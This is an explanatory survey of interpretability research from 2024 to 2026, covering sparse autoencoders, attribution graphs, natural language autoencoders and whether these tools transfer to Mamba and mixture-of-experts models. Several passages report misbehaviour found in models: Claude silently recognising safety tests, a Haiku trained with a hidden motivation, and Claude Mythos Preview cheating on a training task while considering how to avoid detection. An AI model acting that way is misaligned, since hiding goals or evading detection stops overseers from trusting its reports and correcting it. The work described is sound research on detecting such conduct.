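On a lenient reading, transformers reached the general-tooling milestone in July 2024 with Gemma Scope, seven years after their first use and five years and nine months after BERT made them standard. If the milestone requires tools for every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, the date is December 2025, eight and a half years after first use. Neither date applies to the systems behind ChatGPT or Claude, which are much larger and have private weights, so outsiders still lack tools that work on them.

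### Tracing an answer back through the model

An SAE lists the features active at one point in a model but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing those connections, which it calls attribution graphs. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it, the procedure goes like this:

1. Train a transcoder. An SAE learns to reproduce the activity it receives. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, through a small number of active features, so it can stand in for the MLP. The Anthropic version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads the stream at layer k can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ, where a_k holds the feature values at layer k.
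2. Run one prompt through the original model. Record its attention patterns and normalisation factors and hold them fixed. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, so that the final answer matches exactly.
3. Calculate the connections. With those quantities fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features, and the strength of a connection is the earlier feature's value times a weight.
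4. Prune. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Group related features, label them by hand, and test the labels by changing those features in the original model.

Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has a threshold of 4 and two inputs (the numbers are invented). "Texas" has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and "capital" has a value of 3 and a weight of 1. The total input is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5, so the feature is active. Without "Texas", the input is 3, and the feature switches off.

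Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A shorter path to "Austin" skipped the "Texas" features.

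Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. The team then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The "California" features had the predicted effect in a prompt they did not come from, which is close to the transfer test that most attention heads failed in the work on necessary and decodable heads. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required stronger changes.

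Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. Changing the features at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether Haiku had not planned ahead in the others or the transcoder had missed the features.

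### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, and they say that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It is still the closest published figure to a success rate for circuit tracing in a production model.

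Ameisen and colleagues tested the method more formally, mostly on an 18-layer research model. They replaced its MLPs with the largest transcoder. On prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, the two models had the same most likely next token 50 per cent of the time. When the team removed one feature, the size of the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graph had assigned. One layer after a change, the two models responded in similar directions, but the differences grew through later layers. The graphs are therefore better at suggesting explanations than at proving them, so interventions on the original model are important for checking them.

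Holding attention patterns fixed also limits what attribution graphs can explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that attention went to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had explained that step in a two-layer model in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a kind of regression here. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

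On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for tracing circuits in popular open models, two months after the papers that introduced the method. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library needs transcoders that have already been trained for the model. Gemma Scope 2 supplies them for Gemma 3, but includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest sizes.

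### Activations rewritten as sentences

Feature dictionaries and graphs both need a trained person to interpret them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published on 7 May, describes a tool whose output is ordinary text. The tool uses three copies of the same language model. A frozen copy supplies the activations, a second copy (the verbaliser) writes a description of each activation, and a third (the reconstructor) tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser and reconstructor together when the recreated activation is close to the original.

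A natural language autoencoder uses a passage of text as its bottleneck, where an SAE uses a short list of active slots. The text can express "planning to end the line with rabbit" without a slot reserved for that idea. However, the training goal rewards reconstruction, not truth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the descriptions became more informative over training anyway. They still contain errors. One claimed that the input included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. People can catch that kind of mistake by checking the input, but they have no such check for a false claim about the model's reasoning.

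Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude treats a safety test as a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed such signs 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share, it was under 1 per cent.

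The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that the verbaliser isn't simply prone to mentioning tests. But the verbaliser is also a copy of Claude, and it may infer that a test scenario is artificial from what the activation reveals about the text. Some of the 16 per cent could therefore reflect its own inference rather than a judgement by the frozen copy.

A harder trial used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor without access to the training data had to find the motivation. It succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

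### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its processing automatically, while a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues claim that something with the same function has developed in language models.

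Gurnee and colleagues use a tool called the Jacobian lens. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, it measures the average causal effect of an activation on the model's later outputs. A small change to an activation shifts the scores of the words the model might say next, and the Jacobian is the table of those shifts. The table for a single prompt partly reflects the peculiarities of that prompt, so they average over many contexts. The activations with strong average effects are those the model is "poised to verbalize", and together they make up what the paper calls the J-space.

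The older logit lens reads a middle layer as if later layers would change nothing important. The Jacobian lens estimates what the later layers do on average, but averaging can hide effects that vary by context. For example, an activation that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero.

In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space patterns also affected performance on tasks that require silent intermediate steps, although they were smaller than other activity. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Claude mostly did not need the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall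 simple facts.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed Anthropic's work with one of its researchers while the company was still writing it up, and some of the experiments changed in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Informed critics had therefore examined the comparison with the brain before publication. For interpretability, the more useful result is that some of a model's reasoning passes through a part that researchers can read as words. Most of what the model does happens elsewhere, and the lens was not built to read it.

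### How long a new transformer waits

Once researchers had these methods, each new transformer needed only a new set of dictionaries, but the wait for those dictionaries has varied a good deal.

| Model | Released | Tool | Published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | SAEs (findings only) | 21 May 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | 5 weeks |
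| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Attribution graphs (findings only) | 27 March 2025 | 5 months |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | 19 December 2025 | 9 months |

The wait for Gemma tools grew from five weeks to nine months, partly because the first suite covered fewer models and only some layers of the largest one. DeepMind's researchers work for the company that makes Gemma, so they could have started on either suite before the models were public. Four models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that tools can be slow to arrive even when the architecture is familiar.

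Companies also replace models quickly. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The method carried over to the new model, but the 34 million labelled slots were specific to Claude 3 Sonnet.

A laboratory can use interpretability tools on its own models before releasing them. Anthropic says that before deployment it used natural language autoencoders in its alignment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (system card published in April 2026). When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

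Outsiders learned of the method in May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the code and trained versions for several open models, but nobody outside the company can run the tool on Claude. For a closed model, the public therefore depends on the developer's account of its own check. The tool generates hundreds of tokens of description for every activation, so it is impractical to read a long transcript in full or to monitor a model throughout training. Anthropic instead looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and seeks independent evidence before trusting them.

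### Whether the tools are mature

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that extremely capable AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and that people needed to understand it first. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he compared the eventual tool to a brain scan.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a less hopeful conclusion a month earlier. It had tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of prompt not seen in training. Ordinary probes did better than classifiers built from SAE features. The team decided to put less work into improving SAEs.

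This result fits better with Anthropic's work than it first seems to. Templeton and colleagues had also compared features with simple directions, computed from the few examples they had used to find each feature. The features were easier to interpret and mostly better at steering Claude. A probe works better when researchers know what they are looking for and have plenty of labelled examples, while a dictionary is more useful when they have few examples or do not know what to look for, as with the internal-conflict feature that Templeton's team came across while studying a false claim by Claude. DeepMind tested the first situation, and any test for harmful intent favours a probe because the target is known in advance.

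In December 2025 DeepMind's team proposed what it called a pragmatic approach, which was to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with checkable answers, and try simple methods before elaborate ones. The same month it released Gemma Scope 2 and said in the announcement that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hoped others would find the suite useful.

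Neel Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI on its own and should be one safeguard among several. Lindsey and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who made the graphs, wrote that finding nothing suspicious would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily miss a problem.

According to Anthropic's interpretability page, the team's early work concentrated on mapping internal mechanisms, and it now increasingly applies its methods to real models. The two groups have therefore moved in the same direction, though Anthropic still develops new general-purpose readers such as the autoencoders. Researchers also disagree about the basic unit. Cammarata argues that neurons would serve for much of what researchers now use dictionaries to do.

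Amodei's deadline has not yet passed. The closest published figure to his goal of reliably detecting most problems is the 12 to 15 per cent from the audit of the planted motivation, which is far below it. Pre-release checks are worth running because they have found real faults, but the tools are not mature enough for a clean result to be strong evidence that a model has none.

### What remains unexplained

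Nine years after transformers were first used, explanations cover only selected behaviours on selected prompts. Each attribution graph applies to a single prompt. Researchers could in principle find rules that hold for every prompt by reading the transcoder's weights, but Ameisen and colleagues found those weights harder to interpret than the graphs because unrelated features interfere with one another. Their main success with this approach was explaining how the model adds small numbers.

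Unusual inputs are also difficult to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had learned mostly from ordinary text, but people trying to get around a model's safeguards write prompts like this one.

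A graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, though sometimes a feature's inactivity explains the output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan switches them off, so Haiku answers, while an invented name such as "Michael Batkin" leaves them on. Researchers discovered this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which worked because they already suspected that familiarity mattered. They have no general way to find the inactive feature that matters among tens of millions of others.

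## State-space models from 2021 to 2026: which transformer tools carried over

A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length, and the model has to store keys and values for every token it has read. State-space models avoid both problems by using a running memory of fixed size, as earlier recurrent networks did. By the time state-space models could compete with transformers on language, researchers had already developed activation patching and sparse autoencoders and had found induction heads. State-space models are therefore a test of whether these tools and findings carry over to an architecture they were not developed for.

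### The recurrence

Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré posted S4, an early state-space model, in late 2021. Its core is a pair of equations:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

y_t = C h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is a number computed from the current token, h_t is the recurrent state (a short list of numbers), and y_t is the output. A determines how much of the old state carries over, B how the input enters the state, and C how the state contributes to the output. D passes the input directly to the output.

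Unlike an LSTM's recurrence, a state-space model's has no tanh, only multiplication and addition. Two steps therefore combine into one formula, h₂ = A²h₀ + ABx₁ + Bx₂, so a computer can process separate stretches of text at the same time and join the results afterwards. This makes training much faster.

A, B and C are the same for every token in S4, so the state forgets "the" and "boys" at the same rate. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, computes them from the token instead. In simplified notation, the equations that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out are

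Δ_t = softplus(w · X_t + b)

A_t = exp(−Δ_t a)

B_t = Δ_t W_B X_t

C_t = W_C X_t

h_t = A_t × h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

X_t lists all of a layer's values at token t, and x_t is one of them. Each value has its own state, so a layer runs many of these recurrences in parallel. The learned weights are w, b, W_B, W_C and a, where a holds positive decay rates. Softplus(z) is log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so every entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the state from growing uncontrollably.

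A larger step size Δ makes the state forget faster and take in more of each new input, while a Δ near zero leaves it almost unchanged. The table follows one state number through "The boys near the car", using invented values. The decay rate is 1, and the input is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones.

| Token | Δ | Fraction kept | Input | Written | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
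| The | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boys | 2 | 0.14 | +1 | +2 | +2.00 |
| near | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | +1.98 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | +1.96 |
| car | 0.01 | 0.99 | −1 | −0.01 | +1.93 |

The state still indicates a plural subject at the end. With Δ at 2 for "car", it would have finished at −1.73.

Before the recurrence, each Mamba layer also applies a short convolution along the text:

c_t = SiLU( w₀x_t + w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_{t−2} + w₃x_{t−3} )

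SiLU is a smooth function that flattens negative values towards zero. The recurrence takes c_t as input instead of the raw x_t. The layer then multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate computed from the current token and adds the product to the residual stream. The layer has no attention heads and no separate MLP.

Tokens interact in the convolution, which reaches a few tokens back, and in the recurrent state, which can reach back any distance. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. In a transformer, tokens interact only through attention.

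### An attention table inside the recurrence

Since the update only multiplies and adds, a researcher who records every Δ and holds it fixed can write Mamba's output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. The weight that token t gives to token s is

α(t, s) = Σ_m C_t[m] · exp( −a[m] (Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_t) ) · B_s[m]

where m runs over the numbers in the state. In the toy example, with C at 1, the last token gives "boys" a weight of 1.94 and "car" a weight of 0.01. Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf published this "hidden attention" in March 2024, three months after Mamba.

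These tables need more careful reading than a transformer's attention maps. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the formula in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* and point out that the weights do not sum to 1 and shrink exponentially with distance. The convolution also mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the recurrence, so a large weight on one word may reflect the word before it.

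In spring 2024, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau located facts in Mamba and edited them with ROME, a method for changing a single fact stored in a transformer's weights.

### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (April 2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three transformer interpretability methods, almost unchanged, on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent architecture designed for fast training.

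The steering experiments used pairs of prompts containing the same two-choice question, one ending with the answer that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average residual streams at the answer letter, and a multiple of it was added while the model ran. The experiments covered seven behaviours on Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B, alongside transformers of similar size.

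Steering had modest effects, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data. It hardly affected sycophancy or refusal in Mamba. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more consistently across layers. For each model, Paulo and colleagues reported the largest effect they found at any layer.

They expected a compressed memory to make steering easier, so they built a second kind of steering vector from the recurrent state. It worked, but using both kinds together had only a slightly larger effect than using one, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already reaches the state. In one demonstration, they added a "French minus English" vector to RWKV's state at a single token, just before the model's reply, and the model wrote its whole story about a dog in French. Transformers are usually steered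 by adding the vector at every token they generate.

The tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction to the logit lens at each layer, was the easiest method to carry over. Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three Mamba models (790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. As in transformers, predictions improved steadily with depth, and the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer. Mamba's early layers gave worse predictions than those of the other models because Mamba uses the same table to convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to tokens. An early layer that still mostly represents the input word is therefore decoded as that word.

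The third method used probes on models with a planted fault. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mamba 2.8B on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the probes could recover the true answer from the residual stream on hard Bob questions. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A plain logistic probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. Scores varied widely by task, from 0.97 on sentiment to 0.50 on squaring and 0.46 on modular arithmetic, where the probes did not carry over to the hard Bob questions. A detector for flagging the Bob cases as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

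Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools work largely "out-of-the-box", which is fair for the lens and the probes but somewhat overstated for steering. They didn't try to trace circuits.

### Layer 39 of Mamba-370M

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried this three months later, with the name task on which researchers had traced a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Their version has three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should name Lucas. They chose the 48-layer Mamba-370M because it was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, answering correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

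With no heads to search, they searched layers. They replaced one name in the prompt so that the right answer changed, then patched values from the altered run into each layer at each token. Layers 0 and 39 mattered most. To find out which layers move information between tokens, they fed a layer's convolution altered inputs at every position. The recurrent state takes its input from the convolution, so this cuts both channels at once, at least for information that differs between the two prompts. The search then went as follows:

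1. Cut the channels between tokens in every layer.
2. Restore the layer that improves accuracy most.
3. Repeat until accuracy reaches about 90 per cent.

Layer 39 always returned first. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set, but layer 0 was in only 18 per cent of them, so layer 0 mostly works on each token separately.

In layer 39, names enter the state one token late. If "Lucas" is the fourth token, the state records it at the fifth. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's convolution could cause this shift. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately patched the convolution's weights for the current token and each of the two before it. The part that reads the previous token was responsible, so the shift happens in layer 39. They don't know what purpose it serves. They also found that the part reading three tokens back was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training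 code.

They then replaced names directly in layer 39's input to the recurrence. They averaged this input for each name and position over 50 to 100 prompts, then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. This changed the model's preferred answer as intended more than 95 per cent of the time. Because the averages came from other prompts, the edit was also a kind of transfer test.

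A name taken from the first list position also worked in the second or third, but names from the first sentence were much less interchangeable with names from the second. The model seems to encode a first mention differently from a repeat, which it would need to do to find the name that occurs only once. The convolution reaches only two tokens back, so it cannot detect which names have already appeared. Some earlier layer must mark the repeats, but the study did not identify how.

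Layer 39 then writes the relevant information only at the final token. In a pared-down circuit, removing all its other outgoing connections lowered accuracy from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

This circuit has been tested, but it is partial. It explains where names enter the state, how the model stores them and where they come out, but not how the model rejects the repeated names or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word. An automatic search found a sparse set of connections that scored 88 per cent on new prompts, but such searches don't identify what each part does.

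### Whether the features match

In *Towards Universality* (October 2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues tested whether Mamba and a transformer learn the same features. They compared Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, with Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12. Both models were trained on the same text and split words into tokens the same way. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model and ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

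The average best match between the two architectures was 0.74. For comparison, two Pythia models that differed only in their random initialization and the order of training data scored 0.76, and two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model scored 0.81. The autoencoders therefore account for much of the shortfall from 1, and changing the architecture lowered the score barely more than retraining the transformer did.

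Matching features also tended to appear at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 3 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 6 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. The team reports that repeating the comparison with RWKV supported the same conclusions.

There are two reasons to read the 0.02 gap cautiously. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 Mamba features to match with but only about 295,000 in the second Pythia model, which gave Mamba twice as many chances of a good match. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that any model of English needs, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both features responded to the same theme but with different strength on different examples. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each feature's score in Mamba with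 its score in the second Pythia model. The difference was close to zero for more than 60 per cent of features.

They also compared neurons. Mamba has no MLP, so they used the nearest equivalent, the values just after its SiLU function, and found almost no matches. But an earlier study had found that even transformers trained from different random starting points shared only 1 to 5 per cent of their neurons. The result is therefore better evidence that neurons are a poor basis for comparison than that Mamba differs from transformers. It also doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that neurons are intelligible, since two models can each have intelligible neurons without having the same ones.

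### Two accounts of how Mamba copies

Wang and colleagues also looked for Mamba's version of the induction head. In sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B, they patched one path at a time. The recurrent state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. The convolution gathered information from the positions of A and B, and that information entered the state at the token after B. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-token delay in a larger model on a different task. Wang and colleagues concluded that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm.

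Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on strings such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3 because 3 followed C earlier in the string. Memory was the hardest part of the set-up, since each string had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. Transformers reached 100 per cent accuracy, and Mamba 91.25 per cent at its largest size.

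To see how each model found the answer, researchers altered the key in the pair "C 3", which ruins the answer, and then restored the second layer's original input at a single token. If the model uses induction, it has stored "3 goes with C" at the 3, so restoring the input there should recover the answer. If restoring the input at the final C recovers the answer, the first layer has already fetched it directly. Nearly all the transformers recovered fully at the 3, while the best Mamba models recovered almost entirely at the final C.

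Mamba failed to learn the task when its convolution was one token wide or absent. Accuracy jumped when the width rose to two, the smallest width that lets the convolution combine a value with the key before it.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their wording suggests. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, A and B are still at their own positions when they reach layer 17. The convolution joins them, the recurrent state carries the pair forward, and the same layer reads it out at the second A. Arora and colleagues' induction test looks for an association written into the residual stream at B for a later layer to find. This circuit doesn't write one there, so their test would probably classify layer 17 as direct retrieval as well. They also never intervened inside the recurrence, because their tools could not access Mamba's optimised GPU code, so they could not have seen an association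 stored there.

Both models record which token followed which and look it up later, but a transformer uses two layers and Mamba can do it in one. Someone who searched Mamba for the transformer's pair of heads would therefore find neither.

Arora and colleagues found the same division on a harder task, in which keys and values form a tree and need not be adjacent. With a small vocabulary and long branching rules, Mamba scored 92.19 per cent and the transformer 80.94, so direct retrieval isn't always worse. An architecture called Based, which also has a short convolution, learned induction as the transformers did, so findings about one alternative to attention may not hold for another.

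### Two conflicting results from 2026

The main evidence that Mamba and transformers differ internally comes from a February 2026 paper by Mohan and colleagues. They compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and reported an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5 per cent of features transferring between the two. If they are right, features that look alike usually do different jobs.

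The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The figures take up one paragraph of an appendix, which does not explain how the team calculated them. The transformer was a GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba-130M was trained on the Pile, a much larger and more varied collection, so any difference between the two could come from the training text. The paper's autoencoder is also unusual. It compresses 768 numbers into 230, whereas those of Wang and colleagues expand 768 into 24,576, so "feature" means something different in each paper.

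Most of the paper is about a separate claim, that Mamba forces too much information through one layer. This bottleneck is layer 20 of 24 in Mamba-130M and layer 40 of 48 in Mamba-370M, next to layer 39, which the name task picked out. The paper reports that multiplying selected activations there by 2 or 5 raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven state-space models. But the reported gains are inconsistent, since one table gives Mamba an accuracy of 72.5 per cent on an instruction-following test both with and without this steering, while the main text reports the largest improvement on that test. Some independent evidence supports the location of the bottleneck, but the benefit of steering it needs to be replicated.

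By contrast, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported in September 2026 that 99.98 per cent of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M (*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*). They recorded whether each feature was active on each of 10 million Wikipedia tokens. They counted two features as aligned if the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was active, was above 0.35.

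That threshold is low. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens pass if they share 52 of them. The team chose it after seeing the results, which all lay between 0.234 and 0.411. They concede that they have no baseline from randomly paired features, and without one the percentage can't be interpreted. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55 per cent of tokens would score 0.38 by chance, while two that are each active on 1 per cent would score 0.005.

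The maximum overlap, 0.411 across 12,288 features, is the strangest figure. Wang and colleagues found that over 30 per cent of features in a similar pair of models correlated above 0.95, many of them tied to a single word. Features like that should overlap almost completely. The low maximum might be due to counting every activation above zero as active, however faint, or to a poorly trained autoencoder. The Pythia dictionary was more than twice the size of the Mamba one, which Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the matches.

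The paper's hypothesis about the few features that failed to align is that Mamba combines unrelated formatting quirks into one feature to save memory. One such feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish phrase. The smaller dictionary used for Mamba could produce the same effect.

Neither 2026 study changes the 2024 conclusions much. Wang and colleagues' comparison is still the better controlled, because it held the training data fixed and measured how much two copies of one transformer differ. It suggests that the two architectures learn similar simple features. The evidence on complex features is weaker, and the evidence on circuits comes from only a couple of tasks, in which the models store similar information but move it differently.

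### Why some tools moved and others did not

The tools that carried over share a requirement that Mamba happens to meet.

| Tool | What it needs | On state-space and similar recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | A residual stream to add to | Works, with modest effects |
| Tuned lens | Layers that add to a stream and normalise their input first | Works |
| Linear probes | Recorded activity | Works about as well as on a transformer |
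| Sparse autoencoders | Recorded activity | Works, after retraining |
| Activation patching | Access to the value being replaced | Works on layers; works inside the state with special software |
| Attention maps | A table of weights | Needs a reconstructed table |
| Head-by-head patching | Separate heads | Nothing to patch |
| Matching neurons | MLP neurons | Almost no matches |

Mamba and RWKV both keep a residual stream, so a tool that reads or writes a vector in that stream at each token can be used even though they lack attention. Paulo and colleagues say this explicitly about the tuned lens. They add that it is unclear whether the lens suits the original 2017 transformer, which normalises the residual stream after adding each layer's output. Mamba, like GPT-2, normalises each layer's input instead.

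Tools that study heads and neurons depend on how a transformer divides the work inside a layer, and Mamba divides it differently. Attribution graphs are also hard to apply, because Mamba has no MLP for a transcoder to replace and no ordinary attention patterns to hold fixed. A researcher can test the 144 heads in GPT-2 small one by one, but the natural units in Mamba-370M are its 48 whole layers, and studying anything smaller means separating the convolution and the recurrence by hand.

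Residual-stream tools can also miss information that a state-space model holds in its state, a problem they didn't have with transformers. In the toy example, the state holds "plural" all through "near the", but the layer need not write it to the residual stream until the verb is due, so a probe on the stream at "near" could miss it. To find it, a researcher needs software that can read the state itself. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used MambaLens, a library modelled on TransformerLens that gives access to the state at each token.

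All of this work used small models. The largest was RWKV-v5 with 7 billion parameters, which Paulo and colleagues steered but did not reverse-engineer. The largest model in the work on circuits had 370 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT-2 small.

### The dates so far

The first interpretability description of Mamba, the hidden-attention tables, came in March 2024, three months after Mamba's first use and a little over two years after S4's. The first tested circuit came in July 2024, seven months after Mamba and under three years after S4. Researchers were quick partly because they could borrow the task, the patching method and the software layout from work on transformers.

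State-space models still lack general interpretability tooling about five years after S4. For the September 2026 comparison, Nagaraj and colleagues could download a dictionary for Pythia-70M, but they had to train their own for Mamba-130M because they found no robust public one for its middle layers. The delay also can't be measured from an adoption date, because pure state-space models have not become standard in leading language systems. Companies have mostly combined state-space layers with attention.

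## Hybrid and altered transformers now in use, 2024 to 2026

Models that combine state-space layers with attention keep most of the transformer and replace some of its parts. AI21 Labs released an early one, Jamba, in March 2024. It uses Mamba layers in place of seven out of every eight attention layers, and in every other layer it replaces the MLP with 16 smaller networks, of which each token uses two (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024, *Jamba*). Other developers have since changed how layers add to the residual stream, or built models that don't have to generate text from left to right. Researchers therefore have to catch up with new parts more often than with whole new architectures.

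### Layers made of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's activity x by a grid of weights W_r, which gives every expert a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares:

g = softmax( W_r x )

output = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the k experts with the largest shares

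Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. A model can therefore have many more weights than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. The blogger Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, says over 60 per cent of the frontier models released in 2025 use experts, but he gives no source.

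Mixture-of-experts models leave attention and the residual stream unchanged, so most transformer tools still run. However, the assumption that an MLP applies one fixed function to every token no longer holds. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot, a tiny change to the layer's input can swap one for the other and make the output jump. Gradients don't capture this jump because they measure the effect of changes too small to alter the selection. To draw an attribution graph, a researcher would have to record which experts ran and hold that choice fixed, as the method already does with attention patterns.

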